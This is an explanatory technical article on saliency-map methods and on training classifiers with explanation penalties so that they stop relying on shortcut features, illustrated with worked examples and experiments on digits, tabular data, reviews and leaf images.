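# Training models to match human-annotated saliency maps, and the reliability of saliency maps as explanations

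## What is a saliency map, and why train a model to match one?

A saliency map, sometimes called an attribution map, gives each feature of an input (each pixel of an image or each word of a text) a score that should show how much the feature matters to a machine-learning model's prediction. People usually view it as a heatmap over the input. Since 2017, researchers have also trained models with a penalty for saliency maps that disagree with the regions people have marked as relevant, hoping that the model will then rely on the right evidence.

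An experiment with handwritten digits shows the kind of fault researchers want to correct by training a model to match a saliency map. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) took MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, and put a 4 × 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 3 had a square of shade 180 and every 7 had one of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random. The network learned to use the square, and its accuracy on the test images was only 55%. In one case, it predicted 3 rather than 7 because of the square.

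The grey square is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions the model is meant for. A distribution shift is a difference between training data and test data, such as a shade that stops predicting the digit. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects less artificial cases. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland fail to recognise a cow at the beach. One network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but poorly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

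An ordinary test set does not expose a shortcut, because it usually comes from the same source as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with training pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three work equally well on new pictures with the same layout. A simple network trained on these pictures used location, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers controlled for location. Someone without a test set altered in this way needs another way to find out which features a model uses, and a saliency map is an obvious candidate.

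### How the methods compute a map

A saliency method computes a saliency map from a model and an input. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for one class, usually the class it predicts, and xᵢ is feature i of the input x.

The simplest method is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the derivative of the score with respect to each feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make saliency maps for deep image classifiers. They reasoned from the linear case, where the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image it behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. They took the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, the largest value across the colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the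 network.

A gradient can mislead because it describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

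Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The maps look sharper, though some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that, as a side effect, a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. If black is 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for the flat-region problem. Their method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

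(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, one averages the gradient over about 20 to 300 points on the line and multiplies the average by the distance from the baseline to the input. The scores then sum to f(x) − f(x′). For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. A different baseline can produce a different map for the same prediction.

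SmoothGrad deals with another complaint about gradient maps, their speckled look. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart, and they plotted one pixel's derivatives doing so. Their method adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

(1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

Here M is the map from any gradient-based method. In the paper's experiments, noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little difference.

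Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), alters the backward pass itself, so it has no comparably short formula. Many networks contain ReLU units, which let positive values through and turn negative ones into 0. The ordinary gradient calculation stops the backward signal at any unit whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also stops it wherever the signal itself is negative. The resulting pictures are clean but no longer show a true gradient.

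Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of on the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give feature map Aᵏ a weight αₖ, the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the grid. They then add the weighted maps and discard negative values, since they want only the evidence in favour of the class:

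max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

In the networks they used the grid was 14 × 14, so the map shows a coarse region and no fine detail.

Occlusion and LIME need no gradients at all. Occlusion goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). One covers a patch of the image, runs the model again, and records the drop in the score:

f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

The size of the patch matters. In an example from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the map picks out the main subject only when the patches are large. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) switches many combinations of features on and off and fits a simple model g, typically linear, to the model's outputs. In the notation of a recent survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,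 g minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z lists which features are on, x_z is the altered input, π(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the saliency scores.

### Two methods, two questions

Two of these methods can give very different results without either being wrong. For example, for f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input x = (1, 0), the gradient is (2, 3), and gradient times input is (2 × 1, 3 × 0) = (2, 0). x₂ is the more important feature according to the gradient, but it has no importance according to gradient times input.

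The gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed. One more unit of x₂ would add 3 to the output, and one more unit of x₁ would add only 2. Gradient times input measures how much each feature contributed to the actual output of 2, all of which came from x₁. SmoothGrad with signed gradients gives the same result as the gradient here, since a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0), and occlusion that sets one feature at a time to 0, both give (2, 0).

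Ancona and colleagues draw the same distinction with money. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the gradient and choose the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which does not fit its own total of $115,000.)

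The distinction carries over to trained networks. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on 2,000 examples generated from a formula they had written, in which one feature was either 0 or 1 and added its value to the outcome. The gradient gave this feature a score of about 1 in every case, even when it was 0 and added nothing. Gradient times input recovered the actual contributions. They argue that much of the disagreement between saliency methods comes from such differences in what the methods measure, and less from some methods being better than others. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) still finds no consensus on what the maps are for, and notes a further ambiguity, since "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?" are different questions about the same picture.

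The choice of saliency method determines what the training penalty discourages. Suppose the square in the corner of a digit image were black, with pixel values of 0. Gradient times input would give the square a score of 0 however heavily the network relied on its shade, so a penalty on that map would not discourage the reliance. The input gradient could still be nonzero there, so a penalty on it could.

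### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well a saliency map agrees with what people consider relevant. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is how well the map reflects what drives the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two, and they stress that a map can have either property without the other. In the digit classifier example, a map that highlights the grey square is faithful but implausible. If the map for the same prediction highlighted the strokes of the digit instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful, and anyone using it to check the model would miss the fault.

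A plausible map can be made without a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines, on photographs. The results were strikingly similar to the output of some saliency methods, although the filter uses no information about any classifier or its training data. Conversely, a map that looks wrong to a person may accurately reflect what the model used. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlights the leaf. A person drawing a box around the butterfly would count the leaf pixels as errors, but the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction.

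*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) measured the gap between plausibility and faithfulness by treating maps of where people look as if they were explanations of a model. For image classification, these human maps were less faithful than the maps from saliency methods, evidently because the models used different features from the ones people attended to. For object detection, the human maps were highly faithful. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model and the task, and a plausible map is weak evidence of how a model works until someone has checked its faithfulness.

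Testing faithfulness requires experimenting on the model, commonly by erasing the features with the highest saliency scores and checking whether the prediction changes. Plausibility is much easier to measure because it needs only an annotation mask, a human marking of which input features are relevant or irrelevant to the correct answer. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes scores based on how many of the important pixels fall inside a region a person has drawn around the object.

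Another common score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. The map must first be turned into a region, usually by keeping the pixels above some threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, used 15% of the map's maximum when locating objects. Suppose the annotation mask covers 20 pixels, the thresholded map covers 30, and 10 pixels are in both. The combined area is 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 pixels, so the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25. Scores range from 0 for regions that do not overlap to 1 for identical regions. A map that covers only 5 pixels, all inside the mask, also scores 5/20 = 0.25, so IoU alone does not distinguish a map that extends outside the object from one that covers a small part of it. A high IoU with a human mask also does not establish that a map is faithful. If the digit classifier's prediction rests on the square alone, a perfectly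 faithful map would have an IoU of 0 with a mask of the digit.

### The reasoning behind the training

Simonyan and colleagues ended their 2013 paper with a plan to build saliency maps into learning itself. The approach that Ross and colleagues took four years later is an example of explanation regularisation, also called explanation-guided learning: adding a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement between a model's saliency map and an annotation mask. For the digits, the mask marks the corners as irrelevant, and the penalty grows with the size of the gradient there. The argument for doing this has two premises and a conclusion:

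- The saliency map shows what the model uses.
- People know what the model should use.
- So correcting the map corrects the model.

Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations describe a model's behaviour faithfully, making them match what experts know should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge.

The claim about people is fairly safe for a grey square in a corner. It is less safe for the leaf under a butterfly, or in medicine, where Geirhos and colleagues note that the aim may be to do better than human judgement. But most of the evidence tests the other two steps, which are that maps show what models use and that correcting a model's map also corrects the model.

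Jacovi and Goldberg give a reason to doubt the final inference. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and that for similar reasons people cannot supply training labels for faithfulness. An annotation mask records what the model ought to use, so a penalty based on masks directly rewards plausibility. As an example of where this can lead, they describe a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. Its explanations may become very convincing, with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the decisions.

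The case for explanation regularisation is stronger than the case for that generator, because the saliency map comes from the model's own computation. Training cannot shrink an input gradient without changing the function the network computes, but it may not change the function in the way people intended. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has a gradient of 0 at x = 2, but its output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0. Similarly, small changes to the shades of grey in the training images could stop affecting a network's output, while large changes still lead to a different answer.

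## How is a model trained to match human annotations?

The loss function that Ross and colleagues used on the digit classifier combines two older ideas. One is to penalise large input gradients. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) added a term to the usual error that depends on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. They wanted a network's output to stay the same when its input changed slightly, so that it would do better on new data. The term treats all input features alike, so it needs no annotations.

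The other idea is to ask people for their reasons as well as their answers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews that were either positive or negative. Annotators highlighted the phrases that supported the label, called rationales. For each rationale, the researchers made a copy v of the review x with that phrase deleted, and they trained a linear classifier with weights w to be less sure of the copy. For a positive review the condition is

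w·x − w·v ≥ μ

where μ sets how large the difference should be. The left-hand side is the occlusion score of the phrase. A classifier that misses the condition pays a cost in the loss. The annotations were fairly cheap. For three of the four annotators, labelling and highlighting together took roughly twice as long as labelling alone, since anyone who judges a review has to notice some reasons anyway.

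Zaidan and colleagues required the marked words to matter. Ross and colleagues did the reverse: their masks mark features that should not matter.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

For a single training example, the loss is

−log p_y + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, and p_y is the probability it gives to the correct class. For a whole dataset, one sums the first two terms over all examples and counts the last term once.

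The first term is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It is close to 0 when the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

The second term is the explanation penalty. Aᵢ is 1 if a person has marked feature i as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only the marked features contribute to the sum. Each contributes the square of the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to that feature. The number λ₁ sets the penalty's weight.

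The third term is weight decay, a standard way to discourage large weights. The θⱼ are the network's weights, and λ₂ was 0.0001 in the experiments.

Each example has its own mask, so the same corner can be irrelevant in one image and relevant in another. An unannotated example has a mask of zeros and adds nothing to the penalty. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the term becomes a general penalty on input gradients, much like that of Drucker and Le Cun. Ross and colleagues also considered deleting the marked features, but they preferred to keep them and penalize their use because human masks may be imprecise.

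### A worked example

Take a model with two features. Feature x₁ is the evidence the model should use, and x₂ is a shortcut that a person has marked as irrelevant. The model computes a logit, a score that it then converts into a probability:

z = 2x₁ + 3x₂,  p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For a training example with x = (1, 1) and the label "positive", z is 5 and p is 0.993. The two log probabilities are log p and log(1 − p), and the derivative of their sum with respect to x₂ is

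(1 − 2p) · 3 = −2.96

The square of this, 8.76, is the penalty before multiplying by λ₁. A model with weights (5, 0) also has z = 5 and makes the same prediction, but its derivative with respect to x₂ is 0.

| | Weights (2, 3) | Weights (5, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability at x = (1, 1) | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| Explanation penalty | 8.76 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 13 | 25 |
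| Probability at x = (1, −1) | 0.27 | 0.993 |

The two models have the same cross-entropy on this example. The weight decay penalty is lower for the model that uses the shortcut, because spreading the weight over two features gives a smaller sum of squares. Only the explanation penalty is lower for the model that ignores x₂. This difference matters when the shortcut flips to −1 (last row), because the model with weights (2, 3) then gets the example wrong, while the other model is unaffected.

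The penalty could instead have rewarded a large gradient on x₁. Ross and colleagues give two reasons against this. In many models, the gradient of a relevant feature should be small when the input is far from the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to another. Also, nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, add that people usually find it harder to say what the right reason is than to point out a wrong one, and that rewarding the right feature does not necessarily stop a model from also using a shortcut. In the example, raising the weight on x₁ from 2 to 3 leaves the weight on x₂ at 3, and the probability still drops to 0.5 when the shortcut flips.

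Using log probabilities makes a large difference here. The derivative of p with respect to x₂ is p(1 − p) · 3, which is only 0.02 because p has almost levelled off near 1. Squaring it would give a penalty of 0.0004, even though the model relies mostly on the shortcut. The derivative of the predicted class's log probability is also 0.02. Nearly all of the 8.76 comes from the log probability of the class that the model rejects. Ross and colleagues report that the log probability worked best in practice. They found summing over classes only slightly more stable than using the predicted class and call the two comparable, so the difference between them is smaller in real networks than in this example.

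With the sum, however, the penalty is 0 whenever p is 0.5, whatever the weight on the shortcut, because the factor 1 − 2p is 0. At x = (1, −2/3), for example, the model with weights (2, 3) has z = 0, so its penalty is 0. With K classes, the derivative is Σₖ (1 − K·pₖ) ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ, which is 0 whenever the model assigns every class the same probability. A model can therefore lower the penalty either by relying less on the shortcut or by becoming less certain. Cross-entropy works against the loss of certainty, since it rises from 0.0067 to 0.69 when p falls from 0.993 to 0.5.

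### The second derivative and the penalty weight

Gradient descent changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The explanation penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training must differentiate again, with respect to the weights. In the example, the penalty is ((1 − 2p)·w₂)². Its derivative with respect to w₂ is about 6.1, so a training step lowers the weight on the shortcut. Its derivative with respect to w₁ is about 0.24, so the step also slightly lowers the weight on the proper feature, which reduces the penalty by making the prediction less certain.

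*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that training with the loss of Ross and colleagues more than doubles the memory needed, because the program has to store gradients for every layer as well as the usual activations. Rieger, Singh and colleagues could train a large image network with this loss on only 16 images at a time. The input gradient still takes less computation than any other map that can be put into a loss. On the digits, Ross and colleagues computed one in 0.000045 seconds, while LIME took 1.54 seconds. This difference matters because training needs a new map for every annotated example on each pass through the data.

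The usual way to choose a penalty weight such as λ₁ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. If the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this will favour a model that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. When they tested different values of λ₁, accuracy was highest where the two terms had similar sizes at the start of training, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ₁ was far too large, the cross-entropy became negligible and the model did no better than random guessing.

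They used λ₁ = 1,000 in most experiments. The penalty needs a large multiplier early in training because gradients are small before a model has learned anything. If the example model starts with weights of (0.1, 0.1), its penalty is 0.0001 rather than 8.76, and its cross-entropy is 0.60, so λ₁ would have to be about 6,000 to make the two terms equal.

### What the variants constrain

Most later methods also minimise a prediction error plus a weighted explanation error, but change the saliency map or how they compare it with the mask. The map usually has to be differentiable so that gradient descent can reduce the explanation error. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) distinguishes losses that align the map with the annotated region from losses that penalise scores outside it.

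**Difference of logits.** GradMask is a method for medical images in which an expert has outlined the lesion. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, first describe a penalty on the gradient of the "unhealthy" output everywhere outside the outline. They then propose a contrast version:

‖ ∂|z₁ − z₀|/∂x · (1 − S) ‖₂

Here z₁ and z₀ are the outputs for unhealthy and healthy, and S is 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere. They reason that a feature that raises both outputs equally does no harm, so the penalty should apply only to features that widen the gap between them. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compares this method with that of Ross and colleagues and notes that the former is defined only for two classes.

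With two classes, the gradient that Ross and colleagues penalise is the gradient of z₁ − z₀ multiplied by 1 − 2p. GradMask omits that factor. In the worked example, its penalty is 3 at probabilities of both 0.993 and 0.51, so making the model less certain does not by itself reduce the penalty. Shrinking all the weights would reduce it, but would also increase the cross-entropy.

**Grad-CAM maps.** *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) keeps the loss of Ross and colleagues but takes the derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, instead of the pixels. The mask then marks positions on that layer's coarse grid. This suits an annotation such as "ignore the background" better than constraining individual pixels, but it works only for convolutional networks. Each grid position also draws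 on a wide area of the image, so a position on the object may still carry information from outside it.

**Contextual decomposition.** Contextual decomposition gives one score to a whole group of features. It starts with the group's pixels on one side and the rest of the image on the other, and carries the two parts separately through each layer of the network. At the end the logit is the sum β + γ, where β is the contribution of the group and γ is everything else. Rieger and colleagues add the penalty

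λ Σ |β(group) − target|

with a target chosen by the user. In one of their datasets, about half the pictures of harmless skin lesions contain a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do. A simple colour rule located the patches, which spared anyone from marking them by hand, and the target for each patch was 0.

For the linear model above, β for x₂ is 3 · x₂, which is a contribution, not a sensitivity. Like gradient times input, it is 0 when x₂ = 0. The method can also handle interactions between features. Rieger and colleagues applied it to digits whose colour indicated the correct answer in the training data. They set the target for each individual pixel to 0, so that only combinations of pixels could count and the network had to use shape.

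The forward pass computes the scores, so training needs no second derivative. One can also freeze a network's early layers and retrain only the last ones.

**Attribution priors.** Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, allow the penalty to be any differentiable function of the saliency map, which they call an attribution prior. A prior of this kind does not need a mask. Their penalty for images adds up the differences between the scores of neighbouring pixels:

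Σ |φ(i+1, j) − φ(i, j)| + |φ(i, j+1) − φ(i, j)|

where φ(i, j) is the score of the pixel in row i and column j. It favours smooth maps without saying where the high scores should be. For gene data they penalise differences between the scores of related genes, and for patient records they favour maps in which a few features have most of the total score. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, uses "explanation regularization" in a similarly broad sense, to include penalties that simply favour simple explanations. These penalties can carry useful knowledge, but a smooth or sparse map may still lie entirely on a shortcut.

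Erion and colleagues also object to the plain input gradient because of the flat-region problem. Integrated gradients avoid it, but computing them for every example at every training step is very slow. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data:

average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

During training, one random baseline x′ and one random α between 0 and 1 are enough for each example, because the errors average out over many steps. This takes one extra gradient computation per training step. Rieger and colleagues called the method prohibitively slow in their comparison. Erion and colleagues attribute the slowness to mistakes in the Rieger group's implementation, and report that the method often trains faster than contextual decomposition.

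**Direct alignment of map and mask.** The mask marks what is relevant, and the loss measures the distance between the map and the mask. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares four losses for masks that are boxes drawn around objects. Suppose an image has four pixels and the box covers the first two. The scores below are relative to the highest score in the map.

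| Loss | Map (1, 0.2, 0.5, 0) | Outside score removed: (1, 0.2, 0, 0) | Inside made even: (1, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1: average distance between map and mask | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy: low scores inside the box | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Squared scores outside the box | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Energy: minus the share of positive scores inside the box | −0.71 | −1 | −0.80 |

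Per-pixel cross-entropy does not fall when the scores outside the box are removed, so it puts no direct pressure on the model to stop using a shortcut in the background. Penalising the squared scores outside the box, a generalised form of the penalty of Ross and colleagues, does discourage those scores but is unaffected by the scores inside the box. L1 responds to changes both inside and outside the box, but like per-pixel cross-entropy it pushes every pixel in the box towards an equally high score. If one of those pixels shows grass in the corner of a box around a dog, both losses push the model to treat the grass as evidence.

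Rao and colleagues propose the Energy loss, which reaches its best value of −1 when all the positive scores lie inside the box, however they are spread. This makes it better suited to boxes, which take much less effort to draw than exact outlines but always include some background.

Some recent work changes the source of the mask. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains a small text classifier so that its integrated gradients match externally supplied word scores. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a second network to produce the masks instead of using human ones. This network learns to select a small, smooth region that makes the classifier confident when given only that region and unsure when given only the rest. The objective doesn't separate an object from a shortcut in the same training data, because it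 lacks the extra information that a human mask would add. For example, the grey square in the corner of a digit is small and smooth, and a classifier that has learned to use it would be confident from the square alone.

*Where Not to Learn* (2026) still uses human annotations, but it searches for a compact set of regions that accounts for the prediction instead of scoring each pixel. It applies the annotation selectively, without forcing the whole map to match.

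### Correcting a model while it trains

All these losses can use masks that people drew before training began. In interactive versions, a person first looks at what the model has learned and then corrects it. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call this explanatory interactive learning. Their algorithm, CAIPI, repeats four steps:

1. The program picks an unlabelled example that should be informative, often one the model is unsure about.
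2. The model predicts a label, and LIME produces a saliency map for the prediction.
3. A person checks both the label and the map.
4. The program adds the person's answer to the training data and retrains the model.

If the label and the map are both right, the person does nothing. If the label is wrong, the person supplies the correct one and does not correct the map. If the label is right but the map is wrong, which is the new case, the person marks the features that the map wrongly shows as relevant.

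CAIPI uses these marks to create extra training examples rather than a penalty. It copies the original example, keeps the label, and changes the marked feature, for instance by giving it a random value. In the two-feature example, if a person marked x₂ as irrelevant, CAIPI might add a copy with x = (1, −1) and the label "positive". The weights (2, 3) give that copy a 0.27 probability of being positive, so ordinary cross-entropy now penalises those weights. With the original and the copy both in the training set, the cross-entropy for any given weight on x₁ is lowest when the weight on x₂ is 0.

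A method that alters the marked feature needs no gradients of the saliency map, so it works with any model and any saliency method. But it requires a sensible way to alter the feature, which is easy for a grey square and harder for the background of a photograph.

Schramowski and colleagues use the same loop and turn the correction into either new examples or a mask for the loss of Ross and colleagues. Their main case is a network trained to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones. The researchers became suspicious because it was almost always right, and its maps showed that it was relying on the agar under the leaves. A plant scientist could then mark the agar as irrelevant.

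With this loop, nobody has to guess the shortcuts in advance. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on skin images to ignore one known shortcut, and the new maps revealed another they had not known about, the dark corners of some photographs. But a person can correct only what the map shows. In one of Friedrich and colleagues' digit examples, the Grad-CAM map did not highlight the coloured corner, even though the network's accuracy showed that it was relying on such corners, so a user who saw only that map would have had no reason to object. Schramowski and colleagues' benchmark tests replaced the user with a program that gave complete, correct feedback, so they leave out the mistakes that real users make.

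### Finding another explanation

Ross and colleagues also propose a procedure for cases where nobody can say which features are irrelevant. It trains a series of models and makes each one avoid the features that the earlier ones used most:

1. Train a model with an empty mask.
2. For each training example, mark the features whose gradient is at least a fraction c of the largest gradient.
3. Train a new model with those features marked as irrelevant.
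4. Add the new model's most important features to the mask, and repeat.

The researchers often used c = 0.67, which typically marked 2–5% of the features. The process stops when accuracy falls or the maps no longer change. An expert then picks the model with the best reasons for its predictions.

One test used artificial 5 × 5 images in which either of two rules gave the right answer. In one class, the four corner pixels were the same colour and the three top-middle pixels were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The first model used the corners, as models trained in the ordinary way always did. The second model, trained with the corners marked as irrelevant, used the top-middle pixels. The third was trained with both groups marked, which left neither rule available, and it did no better than chance.

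The result depends on the cutoff. If the first model in the two-feature example has the weights (2, 3), the gradient of x₁ is 0.667 times that of x₂. This is just below a cutoff of 0.67, so the program does not mark x₁, and the next model can rely on it. If the weights were (2.1, 2.9), the ratio would be 0.72, so the program would mark both features and the next model would have no useful evidence left.

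The order in which the models appear also doesn't show which of them is right. If the first model relies on the proper feature, the procedure pushes the second towards the shortcut. On the digits with grey squares, the second model had already recovered normal accuracy, but by the last round some of the maps highlighted the squares again.

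## Does the training work when the shortcut is known?

The clearest test of explanation regularisation uses data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, because a model that still depends on the shortcut should lose accuracy there. Explanation regularisation does well on most such tests when researchers planted the shortcut themselves, but the results on two collections of real images are more mixed.

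### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Ross and colleagues' network had a test accuracy of 96% on the standard MNIST digits. The grey squares raised its training accuracy to 99.6% but cut its test accuracy to 55%. Penalising the gradients at the squares restored test accuracy to its level on the standard digits. Rieger and colleagues repeated the experiment with a convolutional network. Over thirty runs, the same penalty raised average test accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%, and their own penalty, based on contextual decomposition, raised it to 97.2%.

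Ross concludes that the penalty changes why the model makes its predictions. This seems right for the digits, since a network that still relied heavily on the shade could not reach normal accuracy when the shade was random. Schramowski and colleagues found a similar effect after adding squares to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With the penalty, test accuracy rose from 48% to 85%, while training accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, as one would expect if the network had stopped using squares that reliably predicted the label in training.

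Ross and colleagues also ran an experiment on Iris-Cancer, a table of numbers in which each of the 100 rows joins four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements of a breast tumour. Each iris species is always paired with the same class of tumour, so either set of measurements can predict the label. Across 350 random splits into training and test data, the network's average test accuracy was 92%. It fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test rows. With a penalty on the iris gradients, accuracy was almost identical with and without those measurements. The experiment shows that the penalty can work, but it doesn't show that the penalty was needed, because anyone who knew about the shortcut could have deleted the four iris columns before training.

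Their toy colour task gives an idea of how many annotations the method requires. Networks trained on it use the corner pixels by default, although three pixels in the top row would work as well. To make a network switch rules, the researchers had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Only 50 images (0.2%) were enough if every training batch included annotated ones. With 0.2% annotated, most random batches of 256 images would contain no annotated image, so no explanation penalty would apply to them. In a wide range of settings between the two extremes, the network used a mixture of both rules.

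The evidence for the switch is weaker than the evidence from the digits. Both rules give the right answer on the toy test images, so accuracy can't show which one a network uses. Ross and colleagues inferred the rule from where the large gradients were, but the penalty controls where those gradients are. They also caution that the fall to chance accuracy when both sets of pixels were penalised may be misleading, because the penalty was so large by then.

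Masks can also reduce the number of training images a model needs. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Penalising only the corners lowered accuracy when the training set was small. They suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

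Rieger and colleagues planted shortcuts in short film reviews. They inserted the word "text" into every positive training review and "video" into every negative one. On test reviews without this pattern, their penalty raised accuracy from 56.6% with ordinary training to 75.4%. In another version, "she" appeared only in positive reviews and "he" only in negative ones. The pronouns occurred in about 2% of the training data, and on test reviews that contained them, the penalty raised accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0%.

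The recovery is less complete when the shortcut takes up more of the input. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) made a harder version of the digit task because every method did equally well on the original. Half of each image was a coloured area that revealed the label, and the digit and coloured area swapped places at random. On test images with misleading colours, the input-gradient penalty raised average accuracy from 15.1% to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst digit was only 46.2%.

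### Diseased leaves on agar

In the sugar beet experiment of Schramowski and colleagues, the shortcut was accidental. They had 2,410 images of leaf discs lying on agar, 504 of healthy leaves and 1,906 of leaves from plants they had infected with a fungus. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many narrow bands of light, including some outside the visible range. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones, so a network could classify the images using the background. To correct this, the researchers trained a new network with a penalty on Grad-CAM gradients outside the leaf.

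The researchers had no pictures of the leaves on another background, so they edited the test images. In one version they filled the background with the average values of the non-leaf areas in the training images. In the other they used the average of the full images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Background of the test images | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
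| --- | --- | --- |
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Average of full images | 50% | 82% |

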